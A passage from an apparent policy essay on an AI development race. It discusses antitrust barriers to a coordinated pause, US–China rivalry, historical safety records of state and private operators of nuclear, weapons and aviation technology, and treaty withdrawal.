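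This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where more knowledge raises the risk, but in that paper each team chooses only once and can use the information only to work out how much safety to give up. A firm that can respond to its rival can threaten to race if the rival does, and it needs information to carry out the threat. AI companies release new models often enough to respond to each other, so openness probably helps for now. It could become dangerous near the end of a race, if a developer believed its next model would settle the contest before anyone could respond.

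An inspector can reveal a company's progress without the government owning the company. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed the same. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that each company could admit evaluators on its own, without coordinating with competitors.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

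The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no contract, because each can pace as long as it sees the other pacing. Real companies would like more certainty. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none of them could risk slowing down alone. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, which might include caps on the computing power used in training or restrictions on using AI to improve AI.

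American antitrust law makes it risky for competing companies to agree to a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause could look like one, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

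Courts might not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a 1978 case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers.

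He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model failed a safety test would pause, as would developers of similar models. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be low, but companies would have little reason to trust each other. A formal agreement would be more credible but could be illegal per se. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This would be easier to defend, although one company's failure would still hold back another's products.

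Binding promises, verification and penalties make a pause reliable, but they are also good evidence of an agreement between competitors. Holland & Knight advises companies that a court would view more favorably a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. That arrangement would still leave every company free to race.

Antitrust lawyers disagree about how serious the legal risk is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the division, warns that competitors could face charges if they agreed to hold back safety measures. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for a similar agreement. They had worked together on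 cleaner exhausts, then agreed not to do better than the law required.

European law might be more flexible about a pause. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) explains that Article 101(1) of the EU's treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements, but Article 101(3) allows exemptions. To qualify, an agreement must bring benefits that consumers share, restrict competition no more than necessary, and preserve some competition. A pause that covered every frontier developer might fail the last condition.

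Even a company that expected to win in court might avoid an agreement. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, days after the companies' heads publicly supported a slowdown. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies had agreed to give customers less for their money. The lawsuit shows that even public statements can bring legal costs, but it doesn't show that the companies had a binding agreement.

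### How a government can lift the limit

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some conversations about safety. Officials were mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption made "all of my alarm bells go off", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspected them of trying to keep out new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

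Sharing safety information is different from agreeing to slow down. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the statement a useful model for sharing information about dangerous AI, but notes that it does not settle whether competitors may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it.

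A government could remove the obstacle in several ways:

- The Justice Department could issue guidance or review a proposed agreement in advance. This would reduce the risk of a federal lawsuit, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue.
- Congress could pass an exemption for safety agreements. Felstead's earlier article in Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity.
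- Congress could order all frontier developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities. A company that obeyed such an order would not be conspiring with anyone, so Felstead considers this the cleanest solution.
- The government could merge the companies or license only one of them, as in Bostrom's reply to the case for a state monopoly. A single company has no competitor with which to make an illegal agreement.

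An order from Congress would do more for safety than an exemption, which only lets companies slow down if they want to. An order would bind companies that would prefer to race, and any newcomer that might take advantage of the others' restraint. It would also make it harder for companies to use safety as cover for a cartel, a danger that Trump adviser David Sacks has raised. But Felstead calls action by Congress the least likely solution in the near term.

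Neither is in place. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption by October 2026. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Several bills in Congress would require audits or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam reports in *United States* that none has become law.

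Antitrust law is therefore a reason for the government to act, but not to build AI itself. The government can permit or require a joint slowdown while leaving the companies in private hands.

### A race between two states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Suppose both states value AI mainly as an advantage over each other, so that each loses almost as much from the other's progress as it gains from its own. If *b* is 0.28 instead of 0.20 and the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, neither state gains much when both race. Mutual pacing then becomes sustainable at a hazard of 0.01. But racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.15, because a state that slowed down alone would still fall behind.

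Intense rivalry would thus make an agreement more valuable but would not end the race. This is close to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Merging the American laboratories would make it easier for the United States to keep its side of an agreement, but would not show whether China was keeping its side.

According to Forethought, a single American project might move faster than the present companies, mainly because it could combine their computing power. But it might also be slower, because it would probably have more bureaucracy, and fewer competing teams might produce fewer new ideas. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories.

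Faster American development would make a later pause easier only if it lengthened the American lead, and that depends on China's response. Suppose the United States is 36 months from AGI and China is 45 months away, a nine-month lead. If a merger cuts the American time by a third, to 24 months, and China does not respond, the lead grows to 21 months. If China merges its own laboratories and also cuts its time by a third, to 30 months, the lead shrinks to six months. Alignment researchers would then have less time before the first AGI, and the United States could pause for less time before China caught up.

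China might gain more than the United States from merging its laboratories, because its government may centralize them faster. Or China might have too few chips to respond. Forethought's best guess is that an American merger would intensify the race, but it says the opposite could happen if China had too little computing power or the American merger went surprisingly well.

A merger might not protect the lead from theft either. One project might be easier to guard than several, but China would have more reason to attack it and might start earlier. Forethought does not know which effect would be larger.

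A larger lead might not make the American project more careful, even if the lead lasted. According to the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, when everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. Suppose several companies compete with China, the leader is ahead by 0.4, and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.8. If a merger then increases the lead to 0.6 but turns the contest into an open struggle between states, with an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.6.

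The country that fell behind might also become more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were losing, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Because the participants were playing a game, the experiment is only weak evidence about governments. But it suggests that a long American lead could push China to take more risks to catch up, a possibility that the simple argument for a monopoly leaves out.

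Forethought also warns that using the lead to work on safety could be politically difficult if the government had merged the laboratories to beat China. Officials who had asked Congress for money to win a race would have to explain why they were letting China catch up. Teams inside the project might also keep competing, each wanting its own approach to succeed.

Secrecy would make a pause harder to defend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy and hinders public debate about the danger. A president who wanted to stop might be unable to publish the test results that had frightened the project's researchers, while opponents could point to China's progress. A company has a similar problem with its investors, but a regulator that never promised anyone the company would win can order it to stop.

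Congress could reduce this problem if the law that founded the project counted a verified halt by both countries as a success.

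## Safety records of governments and companies with other dangerous technologies

Formal models can show when an owner would gain by being careful, but not whether real officials and managers are careful. The fairest comparisons come from industries where governments and companies do the same work under the same law.

### Public and private operators under the same laws

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private operators under the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. They controlled for past violations, operator size, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

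| Measure | Average for all operators | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking air rules in a given year | Just over 11% | About 9% more likely |
| Those with "high-priority" violations, usually of pollution limits | Just over 5% | About 20% more likely |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.15 | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report results, per utility per year | 0.69 | 29% more |

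The percentages are relative, and the absolute differences are small. A public power plant or hospital was about one percentage point more likely than a private one to break the air rules. Regulators were about 20% less likely to fine a public violator of those rules than a private one. They also used other penalties slightly less often against public operators, but those differences could be due to chance.

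Konisky and Teodoro think the difference comes from costs and politics. A company can usually pass the price of new equipment on to its customers, whereas a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. A fine on a public agency takes money from the same people the regulator is protecting, and a regulator can hardly close a city's only water supply. Agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court when it tried to build a dam in breach of the Endangered Species Act, and then got an exemption from Congress.

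This finding is a warning for anyone who wants one part of a government to restrain another part's AI project. But most of the public operators were local, and only 15 of the power plants were federally owned. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, instead of only power plants and hospitals, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against treating privatization as the only answer and suggested that governments could also give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

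### Reactors sold to profit-seeking companies

American nuclear power provides a test of whether a stronger profit motive makes dangerous work less safe. When states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those the utilities kept. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affected every reactor in the country.

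Hausman found that after the sales, plants had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and workers were exposed to less radiation. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggests that this is because reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so a company selling at market prices loses a great deal of profit whenever an incident shuts one down. A utility that could recover its costs from customers had less to lose. She adds that this incentive depends on a strong regulator that can order an unsafe plant to close, and that it might disappear if the owner was already about to close the plant.

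The improvement in safety may be smaller than Hausman first estimated. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in her data and method, and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Even by Lei and Tsai's estimates, the sales do not appear to have made the reactors less safe.

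Both groups of reactors in her study were mostly private, so it does not compare companies with governments. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (Karney, 2019) describes the sellers as regulated, investor-owned utilities. The study's result might also apply only to North America. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that similar reforms had very different effects on reactor reliability in different countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

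Neither study measures the risk of a catastrophe, because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose 50 reactors each have a severe accident once in 10,000 years of operation on average, and another 50 have one every 5,000 years. Over ten years, the expected number of severe accidents would be 0.05 in the safer group and 0.1 in the other. There would be an 86% chance of none in either group, even though one was twice as dangerous. Researchers therefore count fires and shutdowns and assume that they occur more often where a catastrophe is more likely. But an operator could be good at preventing routine faults, which cost it money every year, and still neglect a danger it had never experienced.

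### Four accidents at nuclear reactors

Individual disasters can show how operators came to neglect such dangers, but a handful of cases cannot establish whether governments or companies have more disasters.

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale in northwest England, where a state body, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, made plutonium for bombs. The graphite in the reactor stored energy as it absorbed radiation, and staff had to heat the core from time to time to release it. This time they heated it twice, without enough instruments to tell how hot parts of it had become. The government wanted material for a hydrogen bomb quickly, before an international ban on testing. Johnson (2008) blames the fire on that pressure in *BBC documentary reveals government reckless in drive for nuclear weapons*. He wrote for a socialist website hostile to the government, but historians of the British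 program also describe the pressure.

Nobody outside the Authority had the power to stop the heating. Afterwards William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, headed an inquiry that reported to the Authority's own chairman. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the report secret because he feared it would stop the United States from resuming nuclear cooperation (Davies, 2017, *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*). It remained classified until 1988. In 1959 Parliament required licenses for nuclear sites but exempted the Authority.

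A civilian ministry ran the Chernobyl power reactor, which exploded in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. When the reactor was at low power, its output tended to rise as its cooling water turned to steam, and inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly raise the output further. Operators were running it at low power, with safety systems switched off, to test an emergency electricity supply. A power grid official had delayed the test for hours because the grid needed the electricity, so the test fell to a night shift that had not prepared for it.

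Soviet designers had known about the fault in Chernobyl's control rods since 1983 and had not corrected it. In 1986 Soviet investigators put most of the blame on the operators, and Western nuclear experts largely accepted this, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An international advisory group gave more weight to the reactor's design when it revised its own account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993). Almost everyone who could have corrected the fault or stopped the test that led to the accident worked for the same state. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* attributes a poor attitude to safety to designers, manufacturers, ministries and regulators as well as the plant's staff.

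A private utility owned the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of the core melted in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments as showing too much water and reduced the emergency supply. The same type of valve had failed 18 months earlier at an Ohio plant, where operators made the same mistake but corrected it in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had asked for better instructions, but these did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident. The federal regulator knew about the Ohio incident but did not act on it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found more evidence of a shared belief that reactors were already safe enough than of a rush to make money.

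The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which had private shareholders, had a direct financial reason to ignore a warning about its Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 meters at the plant, which was designed for less than 6. Protection would have been expensive, and managers asked for more research instead of building it. In March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 meters flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. The nuclear regulator could have required a higher wall, but it belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. A parliamentary commission blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulator and the company.

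The amount of radiation released in nuclear accidents depended on engineering as well as management. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building, as licensing rules required, and very little radioactive material escaped. Chernobyl had no such building, and Fukushima's containment was smaller and leaked.

### Weapons production and near-accidents

Two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed and nobody had repaired it. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people but, as Davies notes, the Soviet Union did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989. The plant had been built in a hurry to end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Its managers had earlier poured radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from, and no court, newspaper or regulator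 could make them stop.

American officials accepted some of the same risks in a democracy. At Hanford in Washington State, contractors made plutonium for the Atomic Energy Commission and stored the waste in underground tanks, dozens of which later leaked. In December 1949, Hanford staff released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. That was a few hundred times as much radioactive iodine as escaped from Three Mile Island. The staff did not warn the people living downwind, who learned of the experiment in 1986, when the government released thousands of pages of documents.

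Hanford in the United States and Mayak in the Soviet Union both produced plutonium for nuclear weapons, with similar secrecy under very different political systems. American citizens could eventually force their government to release its records and sue its contractors, but only decades later. Remedies that slow would be no use against an irreversible catastrophe.

Military commanders had stronger reasons to prevent an accident with a finished weapon, which could kill their own troops or start a war. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, examines how well they did. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer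 stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

Sagan found many such incidents, and found that military organizations often learned little from them. Commanders protected their units' reputations, blamed individuals, or treated a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked. Still, no American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, despite decades of handling tens of thousands of them. Either good safety engineering or luck could explain this record, and secrecy makes it harder to tell how much each contributed.

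### Laboratories that handled dangerous germs

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials told the public that the victims had eaten infected meat, and the security service confiscated hospital records. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then traced where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

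Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the program, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without it. His account is second-hand, and the government has never published a full investigation. After the leak, the program moved its production elsewhere and continued to grow. Inspectors could not visit, doctors did not know what they were treating, and an official who raised the alarm would have revealed that his country was breaking a treaty.

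No company has run a program of that kind. The nearest comparison is a much smaller accident in 2007, when the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in cattle escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England. A government-funded institute shared the site with Merial, a private vaccine maker. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains. Everyone involved knew the drains needed repair, but the public and private owners failed to fix them while the parties argued over who should pay. The agriculture department both licensed the site and funded much of the institute's work, so the regulator had an interest in keeping costs down.

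### The space shuttle, airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in such low temperatures. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA had promised frequent flights to justify the program's cost and was behind schedule, and Thiokol wanted to keep its most important customer.

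NASA decided whether its own shuttles were fit to fly, and its outside safety advisory panel could not stop a launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while many engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

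Commercial flying is far safer, though it is also an easier task. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one passenger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the airlines, the aircraft and the pilots. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can criticize the FAA as well as the companies. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA rather than to the FAA. Airlines also lose customers after a crash, and their crews share the danger with the passengers.

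The same industry produced the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing was losing orders to Airbus and wanted an updated aircraft that pilots could fly without expensive new training. It added software that pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was about to stall. When the sensor failed, pilots who did not know about the software had to counteract it. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

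The FAA could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing did not fully explain how powerful the aircraft's flight-control software had become. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that an uncorrected fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. China grounded the aircraft within a day of the second crash, and European regulators also grounded it before the FAA did. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, a loss its managers had strong reason to avoid but evidently did not expect.

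The Challenger disaster and the 737 MAX crashes resemble each other more than either resembles the airlines' usual safety record. In both cases, the schedule mattered to the organization's survival or reputation, engineers had information that did not reach the people who needed it, and whoever made the final decision depended on those who wanted to proceed.

### How the Manhattan Project handled a risk of extinction

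Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to consider whether their work might end life on Earth. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could become hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it, so it would die out.

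Teller and two colleagues wrote a fuller analysis in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They found that the losses always exceeded the gains. They also recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and was supported by little experimental data.

A government project under wartime pressure thus identified an existential risk and had competent people investigate it. That counts in favor of state projects, though the scientists deserve more credit than the institution, since no rule required the check. A few people evaluated the calculation and decided on everyone else's behalf how much uncertainty to accept. No independent group reviewed their work, and the public could not know the question existed.

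A later test shows why independent review might matter. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists expected the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. This was a mistake about the physics of fusion, which was also the subject of the atmosphere calculation. Fallout from the test contaminated inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

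The Manhattan Project also continued after the original reason for it had gone. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that the German program was nowhere near success. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the next month, and is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds because Germany had no bomb. The others worked faster, and tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

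Defenders of a state monopoly on superintelligence expect the leading project to use a long lead for safety. At Los Alamos, work did not slow down after news that Germany's bomb program had failed, and the people who might have argued for a pause could not discuss it in public. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue, but a government building superintelligence could also find a new reason to continue if it learned that its rival was far behind.

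### A regulator that promoted what it regulated

The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and, after 1954, licensed private reactors. Its safety staff could therefore embarrass the agency's leaders by refusing or delaying a license.

The conflict became visible in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The Commission's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident it would be safe. The Commission initially withheld their report and approved construction. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow and part of the fuel melted, though the reactor released no dangerous amount of radiation.

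In the mid-1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission's experts calculated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 45,000 people and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. They did not estimate how likely this was, and the accident may have been extremely improbable. The Commission hid the work and did not publish it until 1973, after it had licensed dozens of reactors.

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in two with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Rothwell (1992) explains in *Can Nuclear Power Compete* that one new agency took over the development of nuclear power and later became part of the Department of Energy, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over public safety. He adds that a changing industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the regulator's staff. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years after the split took effect, so independence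 alone did not make the new regulator effective.

The division also left the government's own weapons plants outside the new regulator's authority. The Department of Energy continued to set their production targets and supervise their safety. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, to investigate environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no Department of Energy officials, although the department owned the plant and directed the work. The outcome fits the pattern that Konisky and Teodoro later found.

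The lesson for AI is that an agency has a conflict of interest if it is told both to win a race and to judge whether it is safe to continue. A state project would have this conflict from the start. Kalash's concern about governments regulating companies they partly own is about a milder version of it.

### Companies that inspected each other

American nuclear companies responded to the Three Mile Island accident by supervising one another, because an accident at any company's plant might lead the public to demand the closure of every reactor. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect and rate each plant. The ratings are confidential, but the Institute presents them to the chief executives as a group, so they can see which companies are endangering the rest. The industry's mutual insurer charges higher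 premiums for plants with poor ratings.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how American nuclear companies inspected one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident. Engineers who run reactors know where to look for neglected work, which a government inspector might not. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the following years. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the companies' inspections.

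At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, pressure from other companies worked only after the regulator had shown that it could order a shutdown. Inspectors from the Institute criticized the plant's management repeatedly in the 1980s, but little changed. In March 1987 the regulator learned that control room staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The Institute's president then sent the owner's directors a severe assessment of the company's management, and senior executives left.

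*Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market institute AIER, proposes that market conditions rather than the government should determine insurance and safety. Peach Bottom is evidence against going that far. Cooper takes a more hostile view in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, listing the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the findings of inquiries into nuclear accidents.

AI companies share a reputation in a similar way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage all of them, but that each has too little reason to pay to prevent it. Most nuclear utilities had local monopolies and could help each other without losing customers, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival might learn commercial secrets. An AI model is also harder to shut down than a power station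 because it can be copied and run anywhere.

### Ownership, secrecy, oversight and exposure to loss

No one kind of owner accounts for most of these disasters, which suggests that ownership doesn't explain them. The table lists who owned each operation, what the public knew, and who else could have intervened.

| Case | Owner | What the public did not know | Outside body able to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
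| Windscale | State | The inquiry's findings | None |
| Chernobyl | State | The reactor's faults | A weak state regulator |
| Three Mile Island | Company | The earlier warning | An independent regulator |
| Fukushima | Company | The tsunami estimate | A regulator under the ministry promoting nuclear power |
| Mayak | State | That the plant existed | None |
| Hanford | State, with contractors | Releases of radiation | None |
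| Sverdlovsk | State | The nature of the work | None |
| Challenger | State | The engineers' objections | None |
| 737 MAX | Company | The software's full power | A regulator that had delegated much of its work |

States owned six of the nine operators, but the cases are not a random sample and are too few for a statistical test. The company disasters still show that private ownership does not prevent recklessness. The pattern fits a lack of independent oversight better than it fits either type of ownership. Only the operator of Three Mile Island had a regulator that was separate from the operation and did its own checks. The accident there released little radiation, although the regulator missed a clear warning.

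Accident cases alone cannot show what prevents accidents, because they leave out operators with good records. The most important of these is the United States Navy, which has run hundreds of reactors on ships and submarines since the 1950s and reports that none has had an accident that released harmful radioactivity. The Navy keeps its reactor designs secret and does not need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Soviet navy was also state-run and secret, but it had several fatal reactor accidents on its submarines. In 1961, a coolant leak on one of them, K-19, killed eight of the crew within weeks.

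State ownership and secrecy do not make a disaster inevitable. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the American naval reactor program, insisted on rigorous training, personally interviewed officers for his reactors, and kept control of the reactors separate from the commanders who used the ships. The head of the program now serves for eight years, longer than most military appointments, and can shut down a reactor regardless of the ship's mission. This independence gives the Navy some of the benefits of an outside regulator. But the Navy also had time to build conservative designs, and it knew how to make a reactor safe. A project racing to build a superintelligence might have neither advantage.

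The French state has owned most or all of the electricity company EDF since 1946, and EDF has run one of the world's largest fleets of civilian reactors. Its worst accidents, in which some fuel melted at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980, were less severe than the one at the privately owned Three Mile Island plant. So a state can run ordinary reactors about as safely as private companies do.

Secrecy seems to do more to keep people from learning from accidents than to cause the first one. In 1975 an accident damaged part of the core of a reactor near Leningrad and revealed dangerous behavior in the type of reactor later used at Chernobyl. The Soviet authorities did not give other operators a full account. American companies also failed to share similar information before the Three Mile Island accident, although there was no military secret to protect. But the Americans published the results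 of their inquiry within months, and training changed at reactors across the country.

A company has a strong reason to prevent accidents that mainly ruin its own reactor. Dubin and Rothwell point out in *Preparing for the Improbable* that the accident at Three Mile Island could cost its owner more than it cost the public, whereas Chernobyl did enormous damage beyond the plant. American law caps what nuclear operators owe for larger disasters. Dubin and Rothwell argue that insurance would make reactors safer if operators of riskier ones paid higher premiums.

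According to Trout, the prospect of loss might not make a company careful enough, because its assets are limited, it may expect the government to rescue it, and its founders may be too optimistic. The Japanese government rescued TEPCO after the Fukushima disaster by financing compensation for the victims and taking control of the company, which remained in business. Trout recommends requiring AI developers to insure catastrophic risks jointly, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own and that inspects them. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a financial interest in the idea. Insurance, like lawsuits, would not help against extinction.

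Officials also suffer losses after an accident, such as a ruined career or a lost election. They lose less when they can hide the accident, as officials did at Mayak, and may gain little by preventing a disaster that would happen after they had left. An outside regulator can penalize neglect before there is an accident, and Hausman's explanation depends on this. Oversight and exposure to loss are therefore hard to separate in practice, and they seem to work better together than alone.

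### States took on the most dangerous work

A simple count of disasters is unfair to governments because they have done more dangerous work, producing plutonium and weaponized anthrax while companies produced electricity and vaccines. A state operator that is twice as careful as a private one, and so has half as many accidents on any given task, will still have three times as many accidents overall if its tasks are six times as dangerous.

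Much of that work was also new. Engineers built Windscale and Mayak before anyone had years of experience with large reactors. Private owners generally received later designs and lessons from government laboratories. American companies also hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because a severe accident might bankrupt them. Congress persuaded them in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited their liability and committed the government to covering much of the rest.

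But the selection problem does not excuse all of governments' safety failures. The American government chose to release radioactive iodine from Hanford without warning the public, and the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons program it did not need. Governments took on the most dangerous tasks partly because they wanted an advantage over other states, and they might do the same with superintelligence. A comparison that adjusted for this tendency would leave out one of the reasons to worry about government projects.

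In AI, companies rather than governments are currently doing the newest and least understood work, and investors are paying for it without the limit on liability that nuclear companies demanded. The good safety record of private airlines and power plants comes from technologies that engineers already understood well, under licenses that a regulator could withdraw.

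## How long treaties survive political change

A government's promise that nobody on its territory will build superintelligence helps only as long as the government keeps it. A treaty's durability is how long its parties keep complying with it as their governments and interests change. Scher and colleagues think it could take decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely, so a halt might have to outlast the careers of the leaders who agreed to it.

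### Ways to leave a treaty

Many treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which says how a party may leave and how much notice it must give. According to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties*, some clauses let a party leave at any time, while others let it leave only after a fixed number of years or a set date. The usual notice period is 12 or 6 months. The departing state must obey the treaty until that period ends, and it remains responsible afterwards for any breach it committed as a member.

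Most withdrawal clauses do not require a reason. Arms control treaties often do, and their standard formula lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing state judges for itself whether the events are extraordinary, so in practice it only has to give an explanation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft agreement on AI, copies the formula and adds six months' notice.

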